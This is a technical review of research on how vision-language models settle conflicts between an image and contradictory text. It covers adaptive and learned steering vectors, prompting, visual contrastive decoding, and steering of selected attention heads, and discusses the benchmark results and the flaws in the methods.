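If the image has a score of 6 and the text a score of 4, the ratio is 0.6. Calculating this ratio takes about 4.3 times as long as an ordinary run, but only the training examples need it. Steering with the finished network takes about 3% longer than an ordinary run.

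Huang and colleagues derive the score from functional entropy, which measures how much a quantity varies under random noise. The score estimates an upper limit on that entropy, ignoring a constant factor. The ratio compares two upper limits, so the input with the higher limit may not have the higher entropy. The paper's equation and algorithm also list the two probability distributions in opposite orders, which can change the score because cross-entropy isn't symmetric.

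### Reliance is different from sensitivity to steering

The ratio seems to measure how much the model relies on each input, because the ratio for the image or the text went up when the researchers told models to follow that input. This doesn't show that the ratio predicts how an input responds to steering. Adding noise to the image tokens tests one part of the input, while steering shifts the hidden states in one chosen direction.

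Each input has one steering strength at which the answer changes and another at which the output breaks down. Suppose two photos of mugs both have a ratio of 0.6. For the first, the answer changes from "blue" to "red" at a strength of 1, and the output collapses at 3. For the second, the output collapses at 1.5, before the strength reaches the 2 needed to change the answer. A rule based only on the ratio would treat the photos alike, even though no strength can change the second answer without breaking the output.

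In the pilot, Huang and colleagues grouped samples by contribution score and plotted how each group responded to steering towards the text. This test is more relevant, but they don't report how accurately the score predicts the steering strength at which an individual output collapses. Without that measurement, the claim that the ratio diagnoses sensitivity to steering is weakly supported.

### An extra 1 in the formulas

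AMPS compares each input's ratio *r* with the average for its task, $\bar r$, to calculate a scaling factor:

$$\gamma = 1 + \beta\,\frac{r - \bar r}{\bar r}$$

The number β controls how much the strength varies. The network then learns to predict this vector, which points towards the image:

$$v = (1 + \gamma)\left(h^{\text{image}} - h^{\text{text}}\right)$$

For an average input, *r* equals $\bar r$ and γ is 1. The second formula adds another 1, so the vector doubles in length, although one would expect it to stay unchanged. If β is 1 and the ratio is 20% above average, γ is 1.2 and the total factor is 2.2, which is only 10%, not 20%, above the factor for an average input.

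The extra 1 could be a misprint. If the code follows the formulas, AMPS steers an average input twice as strongly as the method of Parekh and colleagues at the same α. Any difference in their results could then come from adapting the strength or from doubling it.

A positive β lengthens the vector for inputs on which the model relies more heavily on the image. That makes sense when steering toward the text, because the model may need a stronger push away from the image. When steering toward the image, the same rule gives the strongest push to the inputs that seem to need it least. It might still work if those inputs also tolerate more steering, but that link between reliance and sensitivity has not yet been shown.

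### What AMPS gains over learned steering

Huang and colleagues tested AMPS on MC² with two LLaVA-1.5 and two Qwen2.5-VL models. The table gives the percentage of answers supported by the target modality. "Learned" is Parekh and colleagues' method without the scaling.

| Model | Image: none | Image: learned | Image: AMPS | Text: none | Text: learned | Text: AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.20 | 16.05 | 22.35 | 82.85 | 84.05 | 85.75 |
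| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.70 | 19.50 | 49.65 | 85.20 | 89.10 | 89.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.55 | 39.10 | 46.60 | 66.45 | 72.45 | 79.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.00 | 54.00 | 73.00 | 57.60 | 78.70 | 80.20 |

AMPS scored higher than learned steering in all eight comparisons. It led by 6 to 30 points when steering toward the image, but by less than 2 points in three of the four models when steering toward the text. The most striking gains came on questions about mood, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely follows the photo. Learned steering raised the model's share of image-supported answers on these questions from 8.8% to 19.6%, and AMPS raised it to 52.8%.

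LLaVA-1.5-7B still followed the image in fewer than a quarter of conflicts. On questions about position, learned steering without scaling reduced its image-supported answers from 22.8% to 16.0%. Both results fit the earlier finding that instructions don't produce a clear direction in this model, a problem that adjusting the vector's length can't fix.

The paper's comparison with the original MC² vector is much less reliable. For steering toward the image, it compares AMPS's 73.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the original vector's 48.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B, but the two models have very different starting preferences. The eight task scores for AMPS are also in a different order from the column headings. For steering toward the text, the total for AMPS is 76.2% in this comparison but 80.2% in the paper's main results.

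Huang and colleagues were concerned about uniform steering largely because it breaks some outputs, so the error rate matters as much as the share of target answers. They report that AMPS changes the preference over a wider range of strengths than learned steering does, and that outputs collapse less at high strengths. They show this in graphs without giving the error rates as numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AMPS merely doubles the vector, because a doubled vector should collapse at about half the strength.

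The researchers also write that they trained the network on all the samples they collected, and they don't describe a separate test set. If the training data included the test questions, the network had already learned vectors for those inputs, and both AMPS and learned steering might score lower on new photos.

To test the adaptive part of AMPS directly, one could shuffle the contribution ratios among the training inputs while keeping the same network and average strength. If AMPS did better with the real ratios on new conflicts, without producing more broken output, the gain would come from matching the strength to the input. If the shuffled version did equally well, a stronger vector for every input would explain the results.

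## Why prompts, decoding changes and steering vectors leave the conflict unsolved

Someone who can't retrain a model can still reword the prompt, change how the model picks each word, or add a steering vector. Pan and colleagues compared these approaches on the 2,000 conflicts in MC². The models wrote short answers instead of choosing between two options. The researchers matched words to check whether each answer agreed with the image or the text, and used GPT-4o-mini when that was inconclusive. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of answers supported by the image, then the percentage supported by the text. The instruction and the steering vector are both meant to make the model favor the image.

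| Model | No intervention | Told to follow the image | Told to reason step by step | Contrastive decoding | MC² steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.25 / 42.20 | 61.10 / 28.45 | 41.65 / 50.60 | 53.45 / 36.30 | 59.95 / 27.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.70 / 55.25 | 48.75 / 39.50 | 49.25 / 34.35 | 45.35 / 40.25 | 51.75 / 10.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.45 / 54.55 | 38.80 / 49.75 | 33.70 / 54.05 | 48.05 / 38.95 | 43.65 / 25.35 |
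| InternVL3-8B | 30.10 / 56.75 | 41.90 / 45.60 | 37.40 / 51.50 | 42.35 / 43.50 | 29.85 / 14.95 |

The pairs don't add up to 100 because some answers match neither source. Qwen2.5-VL-7B leans towards the text here but towards the image in the original MC² test, perhaps because that test offered two options. Given only the photo, all four models answer 82% to 87% of the questions correctly. None of these methods brings any model close to that accuracy when the text conflicts with the photo.

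### Instructions move only some of the answers

The instruction "Answer the question based on the image" reduced how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave the text-supported answer from 42.20% to 28.45% of conflicts. An instruction only adds tokens to the sequence, so the misleading passage is still there and attention heads can still carry its answer forward.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B responded least to instructions, and on each benchmark it mostly kept the preference it already had. On MC², it followed the text in about half of the conflicts even when told to follow the image. Pan and colleagues also tested it on MMCD, Nguyen and colleagues' set of coloured shapes with wrong captions. There it followed the image in 85.59% of cases when told to follow the text.

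Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to use the image lowered its accuracy from 64.4% to 59.2% on 1,000 questions from the part of PhD with misleading text. The passage about the ceramic knife describes the knife as "prominently featured in the image", so the instruction to answer "based on the image" could lead a model to rely on the passage. Pan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Asking a model to balance the two modalities is no more dependable. Lee and colleagues repeated their two-passage test on ConflictQA and told GPT-5.4 to consider the text and the image jointly. The instruction raised the image-over-text gap from +1.80 to +71.26 when the image came first, and from +63.37 to +80.49 when the text came first. The same instruction brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to neutral in both orders, from −68.97 to −17.54 with the image first and from +73.82 to +45.69 with the text first. Lee and colleagues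 report similar instability when they told models to use only one modality, but give no figures.

The strongest objection is that these prompts were weak. Pan and colleagues call their prompt "conflict-aware", yet it never mentions a conflict. They used more explicit wording to build the steering vector, telling the models that if the two sources were inconsistent, "you should follow the image content rather than the text context". They don't report how often the models obeyed that instruction without the vector, so the table may understate what a good prompt can do. The table also covers only small open models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

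### Step-by-step reasoning has no fixed direction

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On MMCD, this raised the share of image-supported answers from 6.88% to 79.14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but lowered it from 93.07% to 37.88% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The two models come from the same family and were given the same shapes and captions.

Reasoning could produce either result, depending on which source the model describes first. If it begins with "The star in the picture is black", the image's answer is now in the model's own text, where later tokens can attend to it. The same is true of the caption's answer if the model begins with "The caption says the star is green". Pan and colleagues don't publish the reasoning, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

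LLaVA-OneVision-7B barely reasoned even with the step-by-step prompt. Its answers on MC² averaged 2.5 tokens with the prompt and 2.6 without it, compared with 130 for Qwen3-VL-8B when it reasoned. The nearly unchanged scores of LLaVA-OneVision-7B are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning would help it.

On the two parts of PhD, the step-by-step prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by about five or six points. Some of that gain could come from the scoring. PhD asks yes-or-no questions, and Pan and colleagues mark an answer correct if the right word appears anywhere in it. A long chain of reasoning gives that word more chances to appear.

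When testing reasoning, Pan and colleagues didn't tell the model which source to trust. A model could therefore reason well about a mug and its caption and still not know whether the user wanted the mug's real colour or the advertised one. They tested that instruction separately. Testing the two together would show whether reasoning helps a model follow an instruction it would otherwise ignore.

### How contrastive decoding favours the photo

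Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) leaves the prompt alone and changes the logits from which the model picks each word. Its designers wanted to stop models from mentioning objects that aren't in the photo. The model runs twice, once with the real photo and once with a distorted copy, and VCD combines the two sets of logits:

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{distorted}}$$

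The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and Pan and colleagues use α = 1. They distort the photo by adding noise in 500 steps. This multiplies the original signal by 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹², which makes the distorted copy effectively pure noise. Both runs use the same caption and question, so words that the model would favour without seeing the photo lose some of their advantage.

Consider the blurred mug from earlier, where the photo moves the margin by 2 towards "red" and the caption moves it by 3 towards "blue". The original margin is −1, so the model answers "blue". With noise in place of the photo, only the caption's contribution remains, and the margin is −3. VCD gives 2 × (−1) − (−3) = 1, and the answer becomes "red". More generally, if the photo contributes *v* and the caption contributes −*c*, then

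$$\Delta_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)(v-c) - \alpha(-c) = (1+\alpha)\,v - c$$

With α = 1, VCD gives the photo twice the weight of the caption. It strengthens the photo whichever source is the target, so it doesn't help a user who wants the caption's colour. Distorting the caption instead could in principle strengthen the text, but that would be a different method, and the user would still have to choose between the two.

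VCD also has a safeguard that limits how far it can go. To avoid promoting absurd words, it keeps only those whose original probability satisfies

$$p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w)$$

With β = 0.1, VCD keeps only words that have at least a tenth of the leading word's probability. If "blue" leads "red" by more than about 2.3 in logits, VCD removes "red" before the contrast can raise its score. VCD therefore can't correct the conflicts in which the text's answer has the largest lead.

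On MC², VCD raised image-supported answers by 6 to 15 points in the four models. The gain was larger than the instruction's in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and about the same in InternVL3-8B. But VCD also lowered text-supported answers in all four models on CorrelationQA, where the text is right. In this benchmark, a riddle describes, say, a giraffe while the picture shows a zebra, and the riddle's answer counts as correct. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, text-supported answers fell from 46.73% to 36.34%, while image-supported answers rose by only about half as much, from 21.70% to 26.57%.

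VCD is also slow. It took between 2.7 and 5.5 times as long as ordinary answering on MC², depending on the model.

### Decoding changes and false premises

Jiang and colleagues tested VCD and three related methods on their false-premise questions about objects. ICD contrasts the normal output with output under a disturbed instruction. OPERA penalises signs that the model relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens. ASCD combines contrastive decoding with changes to attention. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false premise.

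| Model | No intervention | VCD | ICD | OPERA | ASCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 | 25.10 | 29.98 | 30.36 | 29.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 | 33.03 | 28.76 | 32.82 | 33.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 | 60.72 | 54.77 | 51.74 | 50.79 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 | 45.61 | 53.05 | 40.91 | 46.54 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 | 86.50 | 82.96 | 84.43 | 88.71 |

The four methods worsened results in 11 of the 20 comparisons. All four helped InternVL3-8B, but no other model improved with more than two. Accuracy on questions without a false premise fell in 17 of the 20 cases. VCD, for example, improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results but lowered its accuracy on those questions from 78.18% to 69.11%. In a separate test that replaced an object in the text with a wrong one, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the text 44.60% of the time without VCD and 56.20% with it.

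VCD may work better with captions than with false premises, which often need correcting. If a question asks for the colour of a ball that isn't in the photo, strengthening the photo's influence could just as easily favour "blue", the colour of the sea, as "There is no ball". This would explain why VCD helped every model on MC² but had such uneven results here, though the two tests also use different questions and scoring.

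Jiang and colleagues ran the competing methods with official or recommended settings but tuned their own method's settings on a validation set. Tuning the others might improve their figures in the table, but the improvement would have to be large to make any of them dependable across models.

### Fewer text answers without more image answers

Steering InternVL3-8B towards the image with the MC² vector cut its text-supported answers from 56.75% to 14.95%, but its image-supported answers barely changed, from 30.10% to 29.85%. At least 55.2% of its answers then matched neither source, up from about 13%. The share of answers matching neither source also rose from 12% to 38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 12% to 31% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

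InternVL3-8B follows the image no more often than before, but its Vision Ratio rises from 35% to 67%, which would make the intervention look successful.

Lowering the probability of one answer doesn't necessarily make the photo's answer the most probable. Suppose a model gives "blue" 60%, "grey" 18% and "red" 12%, with the rest spread over other words. Lowering only the logit of "blue" far enough makes the model answer "grey", even if the photo shows red, because the other words keep their order. The steering vector also needs to make the photo's answer more probable than the other alternatives. In InternVL3-8B it evidently didn't do so often enough, even though the model can answer 82.5% of the questions from the photo alone.

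Pan and colleagues don't explain what the unmatched answers were. These could be wrong answers that neither source supports, refusals, statements that the sources disagree, or meaningless text. Pan and colleagues recorded how often their scoring failed to extract an answer but didn't publish that figure.

Most of InternVL3-8B's unmatched answers can't be the long, repetitive text that generation collapse often produces. Its steered answers averaged 3.9 tokens, with a limit of 128, and the average would have been higher if more than about 2% of them had reached the limit. The unmatched answers could still be short and meaningless. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average length rose from 7.5 to 21.6 tokens, so a larger share of its answers could be runaway output.

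Steering can fail even when it is directed towards the text. On CorrelationQA, the text-directed vector lowered the share of text-supported answers from 48.70% to 18.16% in InternVL3-8B, from 44.69% to 16.82% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 46.73% to 27.42% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This may be because CorrelationQA's riddles never name their answer, whereas Pan and colleagues built the vector from MC² passages, which usually do. A model steered towards the text might repeat a word such as "mammal" instead of working out "giraffe". The vector was much more effective where the text states the answer. With it, InternVL3-8B gave the text-supported answer in 74.00% of MC² conflicts and in 98.53% of those in CLASH, a benchmark of photos with short contradictory captions.

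The steering vector may have been too strong for some models. Pan and colleagues reduced its strength for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose share of unmatched answers on MC² rose by only two points, but kept the standard strength for the other three models. A weaker vector might also have limited the rise for InternVL3-8B. The original tests might have missed the problem if they offered only two options, because a model choosing between "red" and "blue" has little opportunity to answer "grey". Either way, a vector at its standard strength can suppress the unwanted source without making the model follow the wanted one.

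### One input order improves while the other gets worse

A vector can also shift answers in the intended direction without making the model more consistent. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text in the two-passage test on ConflictQA. They ran the model on some of the examples and grouped the runs by which passage it followed. For each input order, they subtracted the average hidden state of the image-following runs from that of the text-following runs and scaled the result to length 1. They added the vectors at layers 20 to 23 and tested the model on held-out examples.

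The table shows the image-over-text gap. The last column is a plain average of the two orders.

| Steering strength | Image first | Text first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −38.64 | +77.77 | +19.57 |
| 1 | −45.05 | +80.64 | +17.80 |
| 3 | −70.21 | +64.95 | −2.63 |
| 5 | −86.96 | +60.00 | −13.48 |

Before steering, the model favoured the image when the text came first, and strong steering partly corrected this. When the image came first, the model already favoured the text, and steering more than doubled the imbalance. At a strength of 3, the gap averages close to zero across the two orders, so a test that mixed them would make the model look almost perfectly balanced. But reversing the order now moves the gap by 135 points, compared with 116 before steering.

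Lee and colleagues use this result to separate control from modality robustness. The movement from −38.64 to −86.96 is a success if the goal is for the model to always follow the text, but a failure if the goal is the same answer in either order. A single push towards the text can't make the answers consistent, because the two orders need pushes in opposite directions.

Because the order of the inputs is known, a system could steer towards whichever comes first, the image or the text. Lee and colleagues used a separate vector for each order but steered towards the text with both. Choosing the direction by order might bring both gaps closer to zero. The steering strength would still need tuning for each model and dataset, and an average gap of zero doesn't guarantee that any individual answer stays the same when the order changes.

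The steering in the trial was also weak. The vectors had length 1, so a strength of 5 moved a hidden state by 5 at each of the four layers, while the MC² method moves it by the full length of an average hidden state. A stronger vector might have overcome the model's preference for the image when the text came first, but it would have pushed the model even further towards the text when the image came first.

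### Where a change can still reach the answer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering to help models report the colour of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. Their linear method averaged hidden states over all tokens, took the difference between the averages for recoloured photos and their normal versions, and added it to every token's hidden state. Their other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They raised the 50 features most associated with the recoloured photos, lowered the 50 most associated with the normal ones, and added only the resulting change to the hidden state. In pilot trials, replacing the whole hidden state with the autoencoder's version had lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points even before steering.

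They built the directions from 200 examples and tested on another 293. The table shows the best layer for each model.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Linear: change in points | Linear: answers fixed / broken | Autoencoder: change in points | Autoencoder: answers fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 86.0 | +1.4 | 6 / 2 | +2.0 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | +3.4 | 16 / 6 | +3.8 | 14 / 3 |
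| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | +3.4 | 11 / 1 | +2.0 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, for InternVL2-8B, or 11 more correct answers out of 293. The model started with 48 wrong answers, so even in this case the method fixed fewer than a third of them. The true gains are probably smaller, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried five layers and several strengths per model and report the best layer, but don't describe a separate set of examples for choosing it. They also don't report a random direction as a control.

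Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2-8B, the linear method gained 3.4 points at layer 3 and 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, but nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26. Steering only the last token had no effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that steering has to happen before the model starts to settle the conflict.

Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that a token's effect on the answer depends on the layer. As with patching, changing the last token in the early layers does little, because later heads can still read the color blue from the image tokens. By the final layer, only the last token can affect the answer. In between, each position's effect depends on whether the relevant information has already moved.

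A vector meant to control the preference also has to act before the last layer. If $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $s$ the steering vector, then, ignoring the final rescaling,

$$W(h + s) = Wh + Ws$$

The term $Ws$ is the same for every photo, so a fixed vector added at this point can raise the score for "red" on every input, but it can't raise the score for whichever colour the photo shows. To do that, the vector has to be added early enough for later layers to combine it with the photo's contents, and at a layer where the model distinguishes following the image from following the text.

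The choice of direction may have limited these trials as much as the choice of layer. Subtracting the activations for a yellow banana from those for a blue one gives a direction for that colour change. Averaging over many different colour changes largely cancels the specific colours, and the remaining direction may represent a photo that looks unusual or edited rather than a tendency to answer from the photo. The activations are also averaged over all tokens, most of which are image tokens, so the direction may work poorly at the last token.

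### When a direction can't carry the behaviour

Studies of text-only models suggest that some of these problems affect steering vectors in general. Earlier work found that a vector that helps on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this problem in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

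Two measurements predicted how reliably a behaviour could be steered: how consistently the differences between hidden states for the two answers pointed in the same direction across the training examples, and how well the steering direction separated the two sets of hidden states. Steering was less reliable when either was low. Vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly, which suggests that rewording the training prompts won't fix a behaviour that steers poorly.

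The MC² method scales every direction to the same length, which hides poor agreement between the differences. Pan and colleagues don't report the agreement for InternVL3-8B, so its unmatched answers could come from a poor direction, too much strength, or both.

Even a clear direction may have no effect at a given layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to measure how often each layer already ranks the correct next word first. He compared this with how far steering at that layer changed the probability of a chosen word. He distinguishes three situations:

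- The layer doesn't yet contain the concept, so no steering method can work there.
- The layer contains the concept, but in a form that doesn't line up with the output words. A trained nonlinear network can recover it, while a simple difference of averages fails to steer it.
- The concept lines up with the output words, and a simple vector works.

Across 24 matched concepts and five models, a concept's highest logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. At layer 15 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear network recovered the answer in more than 70% of cases for each of the study's five main tasks, including arithmetic and capital cities, while the logit lens recovered none. Steering had almost no effect at the middle of the network and worked only in late layers. The main tasks differ in format and number of possible answers, and the score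 didn't reliably predict which would be easiest to steer, so it may be of limited use for comparing very different tasks.

Billa's results favour late layers, while early layers worked best for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, which may be because their aims differed. Billa pushed text-only models towards one chosen word, such as "Paris", and a vector can do that close to the output. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues wanted a different colour for each photo, and information about the colour starts in the image tokens. Billa's measure also can't be applied directly to modality preference, because "follow the image" has no single word to track with the logit lens.

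### A readable belief that doesn't change the action

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) tested whether a direction that a probe can read in a VLM also affects a decision that should depend on it. They built a grid game in which two characters hold levers that open gates, and a third has to pass through both gates to reach a goal. The model sees four to eight frames, then answers whether a character saw a certain event, whether the character knows it happened, and what the character should do next. The right action can depend on what the character saw. For example, a lever holder can let go if it has seen the third character cross.

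Linear probes trained on four VLMs with at most eight billion parameters recovered what the character had seen with 78% to 94% accuracy. The researchers then steered the 56 attention heads where the probes worked best, at the last token, by ten standard deviations in each direction. In Qwen2-VL, Gemma-4 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, this moved scores by 15 to 41 points on the question about what the character saw and by 29 to 40 points on the question about what it knows. Scores on the action question moved by 0 to 5 points.

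Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent a partner's belief but don't use it when choosing an action. This finding supports the earlier caution about probes. It applies to modality conflicts only by analogy, because the game contains no conflict between image and text.

The conclusion about beliefs is also stronger than the test allows. Steering along the direction for the action itself didn't move the action scores in any of those three models. The models gave nearly the same action every time, such as "don't release" for a lever holder. If that answer had a very large lead, steering might narrow the lead without changing the final choice, and a score based on right and wrong answers would miss the effect. Measuring the margin between the two possible actions would reveal it. In a modality conflict, it likewise helps to measure the margin of "red" over "blue" as well as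 the final answer, because a vector can move that margin from −6 to −2 while the model still answers "blue".

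## Steering selected attention heads

A steering vector shifts every token's hidden state at the chosen layer, including information unrelated to the conflict. If that is why it damages answers, changing only the components that produce the preference should work better. Pan and colleagues tested this by looking for a few attention heads that move the answer between the image and the text, which they called arbitration heads, and changing what those heads attend to. This gave much better control than prompts or steering vectors. In three of the four models, though, steering towards the image still left MC² accuracy at least 24 points below the model's accuracy when it doesn't see the text.

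### Finding the heads

The search uses the margin Δ from earlier, which is positive when the model favours the image-supported answer. The model processes each conflict three times: with both inputs, with the image alone and with the text alone. The researchers save each head's output at the last token of the prompt in the two single-input runs. They then repeat the conflict run, replace one head's output at a time, and measure two effects:

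$$C_V = \Delta_{\text{image output inserted}} - \Delta, \qquad C_T = \Delta - \Delta_{\text{text output inserted}}$$

$C_V$ is positive if the head's output from the image-only run moves the answer towards the image, and $C_T$ is positive if its output from the text-only run moves the answer towards the text. The head's influence score is the smaller of the two effects, with negative values counted as zero, averaged over the conflicts:

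$$C = \text{mean}\left[\min\left(\max(C_V, 0),\ \max(C_T, 0)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the margin for the mug is −1, so the model answers "blue". Inserting one head's image-only output raises the margin to 0.5, and inserting its text-only output lowers it to −1.4. The effects are 1.5 and 0.4, so this conflict adds the smaller one, 0.4, to the head's average. Another head's image-only output raises the margin to 2, but its text-only output leaves it at −1. Its effects are 3 and 0, so the conflict adds nothing to its average, even though 3 is twice the first head's larger effect.

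A head therefore scores well only if its output in the conflict lies between its outputs for the image and for the text. That doesn't show that the head determines which source the model follows. In the image-only run the mug is red and no text contradicts it, so the inserted output may contain the answer "red" rather than a tendency to follow images. The patch with the yellow banana had a similar problem. A head that only passes on a mixture of both answers could score well in both directions, so "arbitration head" is best read as a name for a head's effect on the margin.

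The researchers scored the attention heads on ten conflicts from MC² and kept the 30 with the highest scores, which is less than 3% of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the other three models, three conflicts were enough to identify many of the same heads. By comparison, they used 500 conflicts to build the MC² steering vector.

### What a strength of 30 does to a head

To steer the model, Pan and colleagues change the selected heads' attention scores before the softmax. They add an offset to the scores of the target modality's tokens and subtract it from the scores of the other modality's tokens:

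$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} + \alpha\,\hat c\,m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for tokens of the target modality, −1 for tokens of the other modality, and 0 for all other tokens, such as those in the question. The steering strength is α. The weight $\hat c$ is the head's influence score divided by the highest score among the selected heads, so it is almost exactly 1 for the top head.

Take one image token and one caption token with equal scores. Without steering, each gets a weight of 0.5. With an offset of 2 towards the image, the weights become

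$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.02$$

The researchers use a strength of 30. In the top head, this separates the two scores by 60, and the caption token's weight falls to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, too small to make any difference when the head adds up its value vectors. The caption token's original score would have to be 60 higher than the image token's for the two to receive equal weight. The question's tokens now score 30 below the image tokens, which divides their relative weight by about ten trillion.

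Pan and colleagues write that the method preserves access to the competing modality. This is true of the model as a whole, since more than 1,100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B keep their normal attention scores, but the top steered head keeps almost no access in practice. Weaker heads among the 30 may keep some. A head with a tenth of the top score gets an offset of 3, which leaves a caption token with about 1/400 of the weight of an image token that had the same attention score before steering. The researchers don't publish the heads' scores, so it is unclear how many of the 30 still use both inputs. They report that the effect levels off at moderate strengths, and that an infinite strength would amount to masking the other modality in those heads.

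### Results on four conflict benchmarks

The researchers selected 30 heads for each model and used the same 30 on every benchmark. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of image-supported answers when steering towards the image, then the percentage of text-supported answers when steering towards the text.

| Model | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100.00 / 100.00 | 79.50 / 86.75 | 81.23 / 96.97 | 46.88 / 58.86 |
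| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.00 / 100.00 | 59.80 / 80.60 | 77.81 / 98.29 | 39.31 / 52.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.95 / 100.00 | 60.95 / 84.50 | 72.07 / 93.10 | 27.18 / 48.68 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97.54 / 100.00 | 51.70 / 86.00 | 72.69 / 95.27 | 36.14 / 53.12 |

Of these 32 scores, 30 are higher than those of every prompt, decoding method and steering vector in the same comparison. One is a tie, and in the other the MC² vector made InternVL3-8B follow the text in CLASH slightly more often than steering the heads did. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its strength and number of heads but left the vector at its standard strength for three of the models. Tuning alone is still unlikely to explain such consistent results. On CorrelationQA, the text-directed vector sharply reduced text-supported answers in three models, while steering the heads raised them in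 all four.

Compared with the vector, steering the heads also produces fewer answers that match neither source. When steered towards the image on MC², InternVL3-8B gave such answers in at least 24% of conflicts, compared with 55% with the vector and 13% without steering. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering the heads raised the rate from 12% to 24%. Average answer length barely changed in any model, so there is little sign of long, repetitive output.

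Steering works much less evenly on MC² than on the simple coloured shapes of MMCD. Steering towards the text brings three models within three points of their text-only accuracy, and the fourth within seven. Steering towards the image comes close only in Qwen3-VL-8B, which reaches 79.50%, compared with 85.40% from the image alone. The other three fall 25 to 31 points short of their image-only accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B still give the text-supported answer in about a quarter of conflicts. The unsteered heads can pass that answer on, which may be easier because the passage states it in words.

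On CorrelationQA, steering towards the text raised the share of correct answers by only 4 to 8 points. The text is a riddle, so attending to it isn't enough to answer correctly. Pan and colleagues don't report how many riddles the models can solve without the picture, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement there was. The image scores, all below 50%, are also harder to trust. CorrelationQA has no image-supported answers, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write them, aiming for no more than two words each, and they don't report any human check of these labels. A model could describe the picture correctly and still be marked wrong because its answer didn't match the label.

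The gains were modest on PhD's yes-or-no questions. Steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards the image raised its accuracy from 64.40% to 70.20% with misleading text and from 69.50% to 73.90% with irrelevant text. The step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy by about as much.

### Do these particular heads matter?

The researchers applied the same intervention to other sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to check whether the choice of heads matters. The table shows the share of answers on MC² that came from the target modality.

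| Heads changed | Steered towards image (%) | Steered towards text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| 30 random heads | 47.50 | 44.55 |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.75 | 50.55 |
| 30 lowest-scoring heads | 47.20 | 42.40 |
| All heads | 77.10 | 86.70 |
| 30 selected heads, target raised but rival not lowered | 79.25 | 86.75 |
| 30 selected heads | 79.50 | 86.75 |

Steering random heads from anywhere in the model has almost no effect, and steering random heads from the same layers as the selected ones produces only about a fifth of the full effect. This comparison is the best evidence that the search finds useful heads.

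The other controls are less informative than they look, because the strength applied to a head depends on its influence score and the paper doesn't specify whether the controls used the same rule. If they did, steering the 30 lowest-scoring heads may have changed nothing. The score counts negative effects as zero, so all 30 heads could easily have scores of zero, and therefore offsets of zero. That would explain why steering them towards the image and towards the text gave results within 0.05 points of each other, and why both matched the unsteered model.

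The same uncertainty affects the result for all heads. Changing every head works nearly as well as changing 30, which could suggest that selection is unnecessary. Pan and colleagues instead conclude that steering depends on targeting the right heads, because changing the rest brings no further gain. But if they kept the influence weights, the two conditions were almost the same, because the 30 selected heads received the same offsets in both and most of the other heads received much smaller ones.

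Another study of the same model makes this reading more likely. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and used a similar offset to direct attention to one panel. Changing 100 selected heads made the answer describe the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. Changing all 1,152 heads at full strength reduced this to 0.9%, because the output turned to junk. At that strength, each head loses access to the question and to the words the model has already written. If Pan and colleagues had applied an offset of 30 to every head, it would probably have caused similar damage, but their model still answered normally.

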